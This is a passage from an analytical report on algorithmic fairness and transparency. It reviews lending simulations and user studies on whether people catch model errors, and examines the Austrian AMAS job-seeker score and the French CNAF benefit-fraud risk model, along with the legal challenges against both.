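In one hypothetical case, an applicant has a one-third chance of repaying, so a loan earns the bank nothing on average. If the applicant repays, the chance of repaying the next loan rises to 45%, which makes that loan worth 0.175 to the bank. If the applicant defaults, the chance falls to 20% and the bank declines the next loan at no further cost. Approval is therefore worth about 0.058 in later profit, while rejection leaves the bank with nothing to gain next time. The bank can thus profit from approving people slightly below the usual cut-off, and a weight on fairness leads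 it to do this for the disadvantaged group.

Valdrighi and colleagues prove a general version of this result for Rawlsian fairness. Suppose that approving a disadvantaged applicant at the break-even point makes that person, on average, less costly to the lender than rejecting them would. Then any fairness weight below some level is a mistake, because a higher weight would later leave one side better off and the other no worse off.

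They simulated this with American credit scores for white and Black applicants. A default cost the lender five times what a repaid loan earned and lowered the borrower's score by 150 points. When repayment raised the score by 37.5 points, higher fairness weights dominated all those below about 0.09. This threshold rose to about 0.19 when repayment added 75 points, and to about 0.27 when it added 150. At these three weights, the cut-off score for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 620, 580 and 550 respectively, while the cut-off for white applicants stayed the same.

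Borrowers can benefit too, within limits. If a person's score rises by 75 points when they repay and falls by 150 when they default, a loan raises the score on average when the chance of repaying is above two thirds and lowers it when the chance is below that. The lender in the simulation breaks even only at five sixths, so a lender focused on immediate profit would refuse people between these two levels, even though a loan would raise their scores on average.

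This result is promising, but part of the gain comes from planning ahead rather than from fairness. A lender that considered future applications would have the same reason to lower its cut-offs for both groups, even if it gave fairness no weight. The comparison also includes losses only after scores have changed, so it leaves out losses from the extra defaults in the first round, which could be large with a cut-off of 550 instead of 655.

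The benefit to the lender also disappeared when Valdrighi and colleagues used egalitarian fairness in the simulation. The policy then closed the gap partly by rejecting more white applicants, whose cut-off rose from about 600 to 700. White applicants were the large majority, so the lender lost more on them than it gained on Black applicants, and it did best when fairness was given no weight.

A lender that judges its policy by accuracy can also mistake harm to borrowers for an improvement. In one simulation, scores could only fall, and only after a default. More approvals led to more defaults, and the Black applicants who defaulted became less likely to repay in future. The policy then correctly rejected many of them, which raised its measured accuracy. The apparent benefit disappeared when the researchers measured profit instead.

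## Testing whether people shown the policy catch its mistakes

Publishing a points table or a trade-off curve helps correct a policy only if somebody looks at it and notices what is wrong. Researchers have run many experiments in which people see how a model works, but few of these experiments measured whether people found the model's mistakes.

Suppose a caseworker reads the points score for the applicant with a monthly income of €2,400. The caseworker may be able to predict the result, 0 points and a refusal. They may show trust in the score by saying so or by acting on it. They may also catch an error, such as a missed payment that belongs to another customer with the same name. A manager who compares whole policies has the different task of choosing a better trade-off, such as B over A.

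People can be good at working out what a policy will decide and still miss its mistakes. A caseworker might add up an applicant's points correctly and turn them down without noticing that a missed payment on their record was someone else's. Trust in the policy helps only if it is high when the policy is right and low when it is wrong, so a trust rating averaged over both kinds of case is of little use.

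### Pricing apartments with a visible model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured prediction, trust and error-catching in the same people. They preregistered their hypotheses and recruited 3,800 participants on Mechanical Turk for four experiments. Participants estimated, with help from a model, what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for.

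The short version of the model used two attributes, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The long version used eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some participants saw the coefficients and others saw only the predictions. The two versions gave the same rounded predictions for all but one apartment, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

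The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After ten practice apartments, the others saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One was invented, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made its price far too high.

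People who saw the coefficients of the short model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than other people followed the hidden long model. They would have done better to follow it, because on average the model was more accurate than they were. They said they were slightly more confident in it, by 0.25 on a five-point scale, but this didn't affect their estimates.

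On the three-bathroom apartment, seeing the model's coefficients made people worse at correcting its largest mistake. Their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people who didn't see the coefficients. The other unusual apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with no model estimated its price better than people with any version of the model, although the model had helped on ordinary apartments.

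A second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided the prices by ten to bring them closer to typical American ones. The main results were the same, so unfamiliar New York prices did not cause them.

### Why the coefficients got in the way

The third experiment, with 1,000 participants, asked people to price all twelve apartments before they heard anything about a model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model:

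weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Weight of advice measures how far people move from their own estimate toward the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and ends at $900,000 has moved a quarter of the way, a weight of 0.25. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the visible short model and the hidden long one, and labelling the hidden model a "human expert" made no difference either. This time, people who saw the coefficients corrected the large mistakes as well as everyone else did.

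Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations for the earlier harm. One was information overload, in which people busy with the coefficients may not notice that an apartment is odd. The other was anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen, and those who understood the model well had guessed a high number.

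The fourth experiment had 800 participants, used only the short model, and removed the guessing step. Half the participants also saw a red message saying the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the message, people who saw the coefficients were again worse at correcting the model's price for two apartments with three bathrooms. With the message, people corrected more, and the difference between those who saw the coefficients and those who didn't was no longer significant. Since the harm persisted without the guessing step, anchoring on the guess can't be the whole explanation.

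Information overload could explain these results, but nobody measured what participants paid attention to. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients did worst at predicting the model's output and at pricing ordinary apartments, which is consistent with overload. But the number of attributes had no strong effect on whether people caught the large mistakes, and two coefficients are not much to take in. People may also be more willing to accept a number when they can see where it came from. The red message would have helped with either problem.

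The message takes little effort to add, but somebody has to know which cases are unusual. The researchers suggest training a second model to flag them, asking people for their own judgement first, or hiding the coefficients until someone asks for them. The third experiment gives some support to asking for people's judgement first, but it also differed from the others in further ways, such as a shorter practice round. A bank should test this approach with its own caseworkers before relying on it.

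The coefficients did help the researchers themselves find a fault. They designed the three-bathroom apartment after noticing how much the model added for each bathroom. An auditor with time to look for faults is in a similar position, but a caseworker on the fortieth file of the day is more like the participants.

### Letting people change the answer

A caseworker who notices a mistake also needs a way to act on it. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, varied what people saw and what they could change. The 280 participants could earn a bonus of up to £5 for predicting how many bikes people would rent in a given hour, based on the weather and the time. The model used one curve for each attribute and added their values to make its prediction. About half the participants saw the curves.

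Some participants had to use the model's predictions unchanged, some could change each one by up to 50 bikes, and the rest could change them freely. People in the first two groups decided beforehand whether to use the model. Those who declined made 20 predictions without seeing the model's.

| Condition | Chose the model | Average error, in bikes |
|---|---|---|
| No changes allowed | 51.1% | 128.3 |
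| Changes of up to 50 | 73.9% | 109.5 |
| Free changes | no choice offered | 100.0 |
| Curves visible | 63.9% | 108.8 |
| Curves hidden | 60.2% | 115.9 |

Letting participants make changes clearly increased their use of the model and reduced their errors. Showing them the curves had no significant effect on either. A small benefit is still possible, since Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect one reliably.

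The freedom to make changes seems to have worked mainly by persuading people to use a good model. The model's usual error was about 80 bikes, while people who could change its predictions freely were off by 100, so most of their changes probably made the predictions less accurate. Still, 68 people beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions. If a bank lets caseworkers adjust scores, they may therefore accept the policy more readily, but the bank would have to check separately whether their adjustments improve the scores.

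### Explanations that reassure people about wrong answers

Participants in both experiments judged apartments and bikes they knew nothing else about, but a person affected by a policy often has information the policy lacks. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, tested a system on its users' own feelings, which they knew well. Users wrote at least 100 words about an emotional experience, and a meter showed how positive or negative the system rated the text. The transparent version also used colours to show how the system had rated each word.

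The researchers measured the mismatch between how people rated their own text and how they thought the meter had rated it. They then asked 41 users how accurate the system was. The fitted equations were approximately:

- without coloured words: perceived accuracy = 7.0 − 1.7 × mismatch
- with coloured words: perceived accuracy = 5.6 − 0.7 × mismatch

The colours made people more critical of ratings they agreed with, lowering the meter's perceived accuracy from 7.0 to 5.6. They also made people more forgiving of ratings they thought were wrong, raising perceived accuracy from about 1.8 to 3.5 when the meter was off by three points.

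This is a small study with little at stake, but the pattern matters for anyone who explains decisions to applicants. A rejected applicant who knows the decision is wrong might become less sure after seeing an orderly list of reasons. People did notice real faults. One user had written "I was not thrilled" and saw that the system had counted "thrilled" as very positive. Others objected to the slightly negative rating for the word "I". The researchers defend that rating because people in a low mood do use the word more. Readers can find real errors this way, but they will also report some things that aren't errors.

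In a companion study, *Progressive Disclosure* (2018), 74 people tried both versions. Beforehand, they expected the one with coloured words to be more accurate. Afterwards, exactly half preferred each. About a quarter of those who preferred the plain meter overrated it because they couldn't see its errors. They thought it took the whole context into account, although both versions used the same word-by-word model.

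Springer and Whittaker suggest starting with simplified feedback and revealing more on request. That may suit a mood tracker, where the aim is to keep users comfortable. In lending, it could keep an applicant from seeing the line that is wrong. The bank should at least show from the start which attributes it used, even if the coefficients come later.

### Comparing fairness and accuracy on a screen

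Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, built a tool for exploring trade-offs between whole models. The models predicted which defendants would reoffend, using ProPublica's COMPAS data. Users could move along a curve from the model with the fewest errors to the one with the smallest disparity. Disparity was the difference between two groups in the number of false positives or of false negatives, whichever difference was larger. At one setting, reducing the disparity between Black and white defendants from 158 to 21 raised the total number of errors from 1,253 to 1,651, or about three extra errors for each unit of disparity removed.

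Researchers recruited 301 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of 286. One group used a version of the tool with a chart of dots, another used a version with the same figures in sentences, and a third had no tool. On the two questions about trade-offs, people without the tool got 36.7% of answers right, compared with 55.8% for the chart group and 65.6% for the text group. The difference between chart and text was not significant. People who used the tool gave better answers but did not feel that they understood the trade-offs any better than the others did.

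The improvement is large, but it may be partly because people with the tool could look things up while they answered, while the others had to rely on general knowledge. Even with the better version, about a third of the answers were wrong.

Users then picked the model that best fitted their values. When trading off errors against disparity, 21.8% chose the smallest disparity, 16.8% chose the fewest errors, and the rest chose something in between. This choice has no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether people chose well. The tool also changed how much people trusted such predictions, with 22.3% trusting them more afterwards and 25.1% trusting them less. One participant lost trust on realising that someone could adjust the settings to produce almost any result, which seems a reasonable conclusion to draw from a trade-off curve.

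Yu and colleagues also interviewed six criminal justice experts, all of whom understood the trade-offs without difficulty. One said the tool could make a trade-off clear but couldn't help with the moral question of where to draw the line.

### Checking weights against examples

In reinforcement learning, the weights that matter are often those in the reward. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) proposes four tests of whether someone understands a reward. The person describes what the system is rewarded for, picks the relevant features from a list and weighs them, chooses the best of several courses of action, and demonstrates the best course themselves. The first two test whether people know the weights, and the last two test whether they can work out the best course of action from them.

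Their score for the last test divides the reward that the person's choice would earn by the highest reward available, so a bad choice can still score high. For the lender with weights of 0.3 on approval rate and 0.8 on fairness, policy C has the highest utility, at 0.936. Someone who picked A, the worst of the three policies by these weights, would get 0.842/0.936, or 0.90. A bank should rescale the score so that the worst option gets zero.

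Simplifying the reward doesn't solve the problem. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2023) describes experiments with simplified explanations of rewards. People understood less about a reward's features when the explanation distorted the reward more, but more complex explanations took more work to read.

Even specialists struggle to see which behaviour a set of reward weights favours. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a self-driving car that receives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. With these sensible-looking numbers, a car that crashes on one trip in ten would average 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward favours it over a parked car, even though most people would prefer the parked car.

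The researchers' remedy is an alignment score. An expert ranks some examples of behaviour, and the computer checks how often the reward ranks each pair the same way. With no ties, the score is

(pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs.

The driving example has four outcomes, which make six pairs: a safe trip, staying parked, a certain crash and a one-in-ten risk of a crash. The reward ranks five of the pairs as a cautious person would and one the opposite way, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

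Eleven people with experience in reinforcement learning tested the score on a simulated creature that had to find food and water. In each round, they chose which of two rewards better matched an expert's ranking of twelve examples. Without the score, they picked the reward that led to better behaviour 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. With it, they were right 93% of the time, or 95% when they also saw a chart of the two rankings. They also found the task less demanding with the score.

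The figures are striking for such a small group, but the score had a built-in advantage because the "expert" ranking came from the same measure the researchers used to decide which reward was better. The experiment shows that people can use a reliable score. Muslimani and colleagues acknowledge that the score could mislead people if the expert's stated preferences were wrong. The result without the score matters more for published weights, since it suggests that even trained readers can't judge a reward well from its formula and some examples.

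A bank could apply the same idea to its priority weights. It could list a few pairs of policies next to the weights and show which policy in each pair ranks higher under them. A reader who disagrees with one of those rankings has found a problem without interpreting the numbers.

### What applicants mean by fairness

Researchers decided what to measure in the trade-off studies described so far, but Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, left that decision to people without AI expertise. Each of the 30 participants spent nearly two hours with a researcher and a prototype that showed a credit model, 200 applicants and the model's decision on each. Participants chose which attributes to protect, how to measure fairness for each one, and how much unfairness to accept. Fourteen of them had applied for a loan before.

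The main analysis covers 26 people, who selected six attributes on average. They selected sex and foreign-worker status 21 times each and age 20 times, but 15 people also chose whether the applicant had a telephone. Some thought it absurd for a credit model to use this. Specialists who work with the same data usually check only sex, age and foreign-worker status, so a standard audit would probably miss the participants' concern about telephones.

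Nobody chose equal approval rates, the measure behind the approval gap. The most popular choice, with 31 of 128 selections, required a decision to stay the same if only one attribute of the applicant changed. People defined their own measure in 28 cases, often by combining existing ones, and chose equal opportunity in 20. Like Bian and colleagues' definition of fairness, the most popular measure can't distinguish between A, B and C if they all ignore the applicant's district. A bank that publishes a weight of 0.8 on fairness, meaning a small approval gap, might be prioritizing something its applicants would not call fairness.

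Participants were also strict. For age, those who chose the most popular measure accepted an average deviation of 6%, while specialists often allow 10% or 20%. Ten of the 26 participants reordered their priorities after working with the measures. Nine said that understanding the measures took a lot of time and effort, and three complained of too much information.

These preferences can't be assumed to hold for loan applicants in general, because all but one participant had a degree and most were under 30. Luo and colleagues also left out four people who thought fairness meant using the right attributes to judge whether someone can afford a loan. Many applicants may hold that view. The participants questioned the model's inputs, but the researchers had not planted any errors for them to find.

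### People with something to lose

Researchers can give participants a personal stake. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), crowd workers were told that an algorithm had examined their work history, then randomly received a favourable or unfavourable decision. The researchers measured how fair the workers thought the algorithm was. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) similarly tested whether different styles of explanation change how just a decision seems.

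*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* reports that explanations made people feel better informed and that a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. It found no evidence that human oversight had an effect. These perceptions matter to the people affected, but someone can feel fairly treated by a decision based on a false record.

Other projects gave participants some control. Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, propose combining transparency with the power to change the outcome. In *The Fairness Fair* (2023), people dividing goods among themselves were more satisfied when they could modify the result, even if they had to do so as a group. The original division already met a common standard of fairness, under which nobody would prefer another person's share once one item was removed from it. The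 extra satisfaction seems to have come from having a say, which fits Bohlen and colleagues' finding that control increased acceptance more than transparency did.

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) let people shape the policy itself, for a service that transports donated food and has to balance equity against efficiency. Each participant built a computer model of their own views, and the models then voted on their behalf. Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and the process improved procedural fairness. Their confidence is weak evidence that the models were right, but they had a connection to the service and helped make its rules.

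Such projects are unusual. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 papers presented as participatory and found that most of the projects consulted people on particular settings but did not let them make the main design decisions. A newer example, *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), concerns recommendations on Kiva, a website where people lend to borrowers. Participants discussed whether to show lenders a broad or a narrow selection of loans. A selection that persuades more lenders to lend also helps more borrowers but can leave lenders with less control over their choices. One participant compared the problem to a market where vendors take turns in the best stalls.

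The table compares what participants in the main studies had at stake and what they could change.

| Study | Participants | Personal stake | What they could change | Were there known errors to catch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | 3,800 crowd workers | None beyond a flat fee | Their own price estimate | Yes, inflated prices |
| Bohlen and colleagues | 280 online participants | Bonus of up to £5 | The prediction, in two of three groups | No |
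| Springer and Whittaker | 41 crowd workers | Ratings of their own feelings | Nothing in the system | No |
| Yu and colleagues | 286 crowd workers | Bonus of up to $1.20 | Which model to select on screen | No |
| Muslimani and colleagues | 11 practitioners | None | Which of two rewards to use | Yes, the worse reward |
| Luo and colleagues | 26 laypeople | None beyond a £15 voucher | The definition of fairness in a prototype | No |
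| *WeBuildAI* | People connected with a food-donation service | The service's own rules | A model that voted for them | No |

The best evidence on whether people catch errors comes from participants with almost nothing at stake. Those with the most at stake were not looking for known errors. Someone fighting for a loan might examine a policy much more carefully than a crowd worker on a flat fee, but might also be more upset, have less time or know less about statistics. These studies don't show which effect would be stronger. They do show that a builder can't assume people who can read a policy will find its faults, since in three of the four apartment experiments, showing people the model made them worse at catching its mistakes.

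### A test with planted faults

A bank could learn more by hiding known faults in a set of loan files and asking people to find them. It should use invented applicants or copies of closed files, so that no real application is at risk. The participants should be caseworkers and people who have applied for loans. The bank should include several kinds of fault, because seeing the policy may make some easier to find and others harder.

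| Fault | Example | What someone needs to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong record | The missed payment belongs to another customer. | The attributes used, and the applicant's own papers |
| Wrong sum | The software subtracts 2 points for repayments at 28% of income, although the limit is 30%. | The points table |
| Missing rule | The new loan would pay off the old ones, but the policy still counts the old repayments. | Knowledge of the applicant's plans |
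| Unfair pattern | The rule on repayments turns away far more people in the south. | Results for each district |

The points table should make the wrong sum easy to catch. The missing rule is like the extra bathrooms in that the calculation is correct but doesn't suit the case, so the table might make people less likely to question it. Nobody can see the unfair pattern in a single file, so the bank would have to test for it separately, using results for many applicants.

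Suppose each person reviews 24 files, eight of which contain a fault. The share of faulty files they flag minus the share of sound files they flag is a better score than the number of faults they catch, which would reward people who object to everything. Someone who flags six of the eight faulty files and four of the 16 sound ones scores 75% − 25% = 50 points. Someone who flags seven faulty files and 12 sound ones scores only about 13 points, despite catching more faults. Participants should also say what is wrong with each file they flag, since a lucky guess won't help an applicant.

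The bank would randomly assign people to four groups, which differ in whether people see the policy and whether they give their own decision before or after seeing the policy's decision. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the bank needs about 98 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups. To detect whether deciding first changes the effect of seeing the policy by 10 points, it needs about 196 per group, or 784 in all. Faults are probably much rarer in real files than in this test, and people who expect few faults may miss more of them, so a further group should get 24 files with only one fault among them.

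The bank could also plant a fault in a choice between trade-offs by showing people policies A, B and C along with D, which is no better than B on approval rate or fairness and worse on at least one of them. The share of people who pick D measures error regardless of how they weigh approval rate against fairness.

Finally, the bank should send the flagged files to a reviewer who can reverse decisions, and count how many faulty decisions the reviewer reverses. If participants catch 60% of the faulty decisions and the reviewer reverses half of those, 30% of all faulty decisions are corrected.

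## From published weights to correction in Austria and France

Two public agencies have published coefficients of readable policies that affect a large part of the population. Austria's employment service released some of its coefficients in 2018, and France's family benefits fund released its whole new model in January 2026. Both used logistic regression. In both countries, outsiders read the coefficients and objected, and the dispute went to court.

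### Austria's score for job seekers

The Austrian employment service (AMS) announced in October 2018 that a system called AMAS would estimate each job seeker's chance of finding work and use the estimates to sort people into three groups.

| Group | Estimate | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| A | More than a 66% chance of at least 90 days' work within seven months | Less, because they will probably find work anyway |
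| B | Everyone else | Most of the training and other programmes |
| C | Less than a 25% chance of at least 180 days' work within two years | Less from the AMS, and supervision by an outside organisation |

The AMS reasoned that expensive programmes did little for the job prospects of groups A and C, so the money should go to group B. A higher estimate was therefore not always better for the jobseeker, unlike a higher credit score for a loan applicant. Someone just above 66% would get more support with a lower estimate, and someone just below 25% would get more with a higher one.

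*Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AMS at first released neither its data nor a detailed description of the model. On request, the AMS shared a paper with the coefficients of a logistic regression for the seven-month estimate. It later explained that this regression only represented its actual procedure, which sorted past job seekers into cells by their attributes.

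The paper showed negative coefficients for women (−0.14) and for citizens of countries outside the EU. A further deduction for care duties applied only to women. According to *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, a 2020 analysis of the official documents, the president of the AMS justified this by saying that care duties had a minimal effect on men's job prospects. The AMS also argued that the system captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market.

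Researchers, journalists and privacy groups protested that the system would perpetuate past discrimination. A member of parliament questioned the responsible minister, the ombudsman board examined the system, and the ombud for equal treatment sent the AMS 20 questions. Epicenter Works, a digital rights organisation, sent eight more and received further technical details about one of the models.

The coefficient for women, which caused most of the anger, is small and doesn't obviously work against them. A coefficient of −0.14 multiplies the odds of finding work by 0.87, so if a man has a 68% chance, an otherwise identical woman has about 65%. That puts him in group A and her in group B, which receives the support. At the lower threshold, a negative coefficient would push women out of group B, but that threshold uses the two-year estimate, and the published equation was for the seven-month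 one. Critics also worried about stigma, since an adviser who sees a low estimate may expect less of the person.

The AMS planned to introduce AMAS nationwide in 2020, but the Austrian data protection authority banned it that August, objecting that the AMS had no sufficient legal basis for profiling people. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) describes the court rulings that followed. The Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS in December 2020, and the authority took the case to a higher court, which ordered a fresh review. On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS, because advisers kept full authority to decide and could override the system.

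The authority could still try an extraordinary appeal. The ruling allows the AMS to use AMAS but doesn't require it to. Five years of litigation had settled only whether the processing was lawful under data protection law, not whether the estimates were any good.

### What the audit found in Vienna

Achterhold and colleagues rebuilt the AMAS model for young adults from its published coefficients. They tested its estimates on 678 people under 25 from a survey of young people who registered as unemployed in Vienna in 2014. Official employment records showed who had then worked for at least 90 days within seven months. The AMS could not assign people of this age to group C, so each person belonged in A or B.

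The model classified 67% of the job seekers correctly in the 30% of the sample kept for testing. Achterhold and colleagues conclude that this accuracy is too low for practical use. About two thirds of the sample did not find work in time, so a rule that put everyone in group B would have been right about as often. Half of the people whom the model put in group A did not find work in time. Of all the job seekers who did, it put only 15% in group A.

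The errors also differed by gender. The approximate percentages below follow from the differences and ratios in the published results.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Found work | 39% | 30% |
| Model put them in group A | 21% | 2% |
| Of those who did not find work, share in group A | 19% | almost none |

Young women in the sample found work more often than young men, but the model widened the difference from nine percentage points to 19. About a fifth of the women who stayed out of work would have gone into the group that gets less support.

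These figures imply that group A contained only about 20 of the roughly 200 people in the test data, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Achterhold and colleagues got similar accuracy scores when they used the whole sample. They had to approximate some attributes, for example by using the number of children to stand for care duties. Some participants had also received support that may have helped them find work.

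Someone who had read only the −0.14 figure would have expected the opposite result, with too many women in group B. The figure was misleading for several reasons.

The −0.14 came from the main model. In the model for young adults, the coefficient for women is +0.20, which raises the odds by about 22%. (A footnote in the audit gives the coefficients as base-10 logarithms, which would make the increase 58%. But it would also mean that a vocational qualification multiplies the odds of finding work by more than 12, so natural logarithms seem likelier.)

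Even the right coefficient compares a woman only with a man who is identical in every other attribute. In the young adults' model, a woman without children has better odds than such a man. A woman with care duties also gets −1.05, a deduction that fathers don't get. Together with the coefficient for being a woman, this gives −0.85, so her odds are less than half those of an otherwise identical man. The proportion of women in group A therefore depends on how many of them have children, what education they have and where they live.

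The coefficients also can't show errors. A positive coefficient for women could have been exactly right, since more of them found work. The researchers needed to know what happened to each person to discover that the model exaggerated the difference.

Finally, the reader has to know what the agency does with the score. The risk for the young women in Vienna was a score that was too high, although much of the protest was based on the assumption that a lower score would harm women.

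Achterhold and colleagues then tried to repair the model. One method made the error rates more equal by adjusting the predictions separately for each gender. The difference in how often women and men were placed in group A fell from 19 percentage points to two, and accuracy fell from 67% to 64%, which the researchers consider tolerable. But the share of people in group A who found work fell from 50% to 38%, so more of the people who would lose support were wrongly expected to find a job. Training an ordinary logistic regression on the Vienna data raised accuracy to 69% but widened the difference between women and men to 30 points.

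### France publishes its risk model

The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), France's national family benefits fund, pays family, housing and income support to 13.8 million households through its local offices. Amnesty International (2024), one of the associations challenging CNAF's scoring system in court, says the system covers 32.3 million people, including 13.5 million children.

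Every month, a model scores each household's risk of having been overpaid, and inspectors work from a list ranked from highest score to lowest. CNAF had earlier refused to disclose the source code, but on 15 January 2026 it published the four programs that calculate the new score, along with a detailed explanation, *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026).

The model predicts whether a household has received at least €600 too much over at least six months. CNAF trained it on about 12,000 files from its annual audits for 2022 and 2023, which check households chosen at random. The training data therefore include households that CNAF's targeted checks would not have selected. The audits found an overpayment of this size in 18% of files.

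CNAF chose logistic regression to make the model easier to understand and explain. The coefficients will stay fixed for several years, so the results of new checks can't feed back into the score and reinforce its biases.

CNAF decided which sensitive attributes to keep by asking whether benefit rules could explain their link with overpayments. It removed gender and address because no rule justified using them. It also removed nationality, even though foreign residents face different conditions, because it considered this attribute especially sensitive. It removed data on people's behaviour, such as how often they log in or phone, and on earlier checks and disputes. It kept children's ages because entitlements change when a child reaches certain ages. CNAF was willing to keep disability benefits for the same reason, but they were left out because they added too little to the predictions.

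There are two models. One has 17 variables and covers months before the government began to fill in people's income declarations with data from employers. The other has 11 and covers later months. A household's score is an average of the two, weighted by time, until the older model disappears in March 2027. The table gives some of the published odds ratios and the share of audited households with each characteristic that had a large, lasting overpayment.

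| Household | Odds ratio, older months | Odds ratio, newer months | Share with overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner without a job | 1.3 | 1.3 | 29% |
| Child over 19 at home | 1.5 | 2.1 | 32% |
| Benefits above €1,400 a month | 1.9 | 2.9 | 33% |
| In-work benefit above €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 | 42% |
| Two or more changes in minimum-income entitlement in two years | 1.3 | 1.8 | 37% |
| Family allowance above €525 a month | 0.8 | not used | 29% |
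| Income at least twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4% |
| Guardian manages the file | 0.3 | 0.3 | 6% |
| Repeated, unverified downward corrections of prefilled income | not used | 2.9 | 48% |

Odds ratios multiply, so moderate ones can combine into a large effect. In the newer model, the odds ratio is 2.1 for having a child over 19, 2.9 for benefits of €1,500 a month and 2.6 for an in-work benefit of €260. A household with all three has about 16 times the odds of a household in the reference category for each. If the reference household's risk were 5%, the other household's would be 45%.

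In the last row, repeated corrections multiply the odds by 2.9. CNAF itself mistakenly writes that they multiply the risk score by that amount. A household with an 18% risk would go to about 39%, slightly more than double.

### What the odds ratios hide

CNAF's table is unusually informative because it prints each attribute's own association with overpayments beside its odds ratio. The two can point in opposite directions. Among families who receive more than €525 a month in family allowance, 29% had a large overpayment, compared with 19% of households without the allowance. Yet this attribute has an odds ratio of 0.8, so it lowers the score. These families tend to have other attributes that already raise their scores, such as high total benefits.

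CNAF's summary chart lists the presence of maintenance payments for children as a factor that raises the risk, and the annex gives an odds ratio of 1.9. But the annex gives the same ratio for households that declared *no* maintenance, which make up half the sample. Both groups are compared with the 45% of households to which the question did not apply. The question appears on the quarterly income declaration, so the attribute probably indicates mainly that people have to file that declaration, and little about maintenance.

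The variable for corrections matters most to anyone who hopes affected people will fix mistakes. Suppose an employer reports a salary €200 a month too high, and the recipient corrects the prefilled figure in two quarterly declarations. If the specialist unit that reviews corrections doesn't examine them, the recipient's odds almost triple, so correcting the error makes an inspection more likely.

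In CNAF's audited files, 48% of the households in this category had a large overpayment. But the files predate prefilled declarations, so none of these households had corrected one. CNAF seems to have estimated the effect of a correction from gaps between what people declared and what employers reported. People who forgot some income two years earlier may behave differently from people who see an official figure today and decide that it is wrong.

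### The associations' objections

Fifteen organisations are challenging the scoring system before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The first of them is La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights association. Their arguments about the new model appear in La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a brief dated 30 January 2026.

French law prohibits less favourable treatment on grounds that include family situation and economic vulnerability. The associations argue that if an attribute tied to one of these grounds has an odds ratio above 1, people with that attribute are more likely to face a check, and that this is enough to establish direct discrimination. The attributes they list include having a jobless partner, having a child over 19, receiving various benefits and having a low income.

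According to La Quadrature du Net, CNAF replied that it can't calculate entitlements without this information. The associations answer that needing an attribute to calculate a benefit does not justify using it to choose whom to inspect. This seems right, but CNAF makes a better argument in its own explanation, where it says the law allows such criteria if the aim is legitimate and the means are necessary and appropriate.

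An odds ratio above 1 is a poor legal test for discrimination, because it depends on which category the modeller chose as the reference. In CNAF's table, couples who both work have an odds ratio of 0.8, a group that includes single people has 1, and couples with a jobless partner have 1.3. If CNAF had used working couples as the reference, the same model would give single people 1.25, and they would count as victims of discrimination under that test. The relevant comparison is between the people concerned, such as a single person and a working couple, and it stays the same whichever category is the reference.

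CNAF's own account also has a weakness. CNAF says it began by removing all variables corresponding to the prohibited grounds, apart from those on economic situation. But a few pages earlier it explains why it kept some variables about children's ages, and the model also uses the partner's employment. The two sides disagree about whether these variables count as "family situation".

The argument about indirect discrimination doesn't depend on the coefficients at all. In October 2025 CNAF's statistics department compared the 5% of households with the highest scores with all households. The associations obtained this study and report that the following groups were over-represented at the top:

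- single parents, and single mothers in particular
- households with children
- households where someone is unemployed, or with an income between zero and the minimum wage
- couples with one or two foreign members, and households with a member from outside the EU

Removing gender and nationality from the model did not stop the score from affecting women and foreigners unevenly. Nobody could have learned this from the annex, where neither attribute appears.

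CNAF told the court that its study was not reliable or significant evidence of discrimination. The associations reply that the study covered all recipients, so there was no sampling error, and that the top 5% must include almost everyone whom inspectors check because of a score. In 2021, such checks affected about 1.9% of households. Inspectors can depart from the list, for instance to plan an efficient route for home visits. But the associations quote minutes of a CNAF meeting, which record that inspectors check almost all files in the top 1%.

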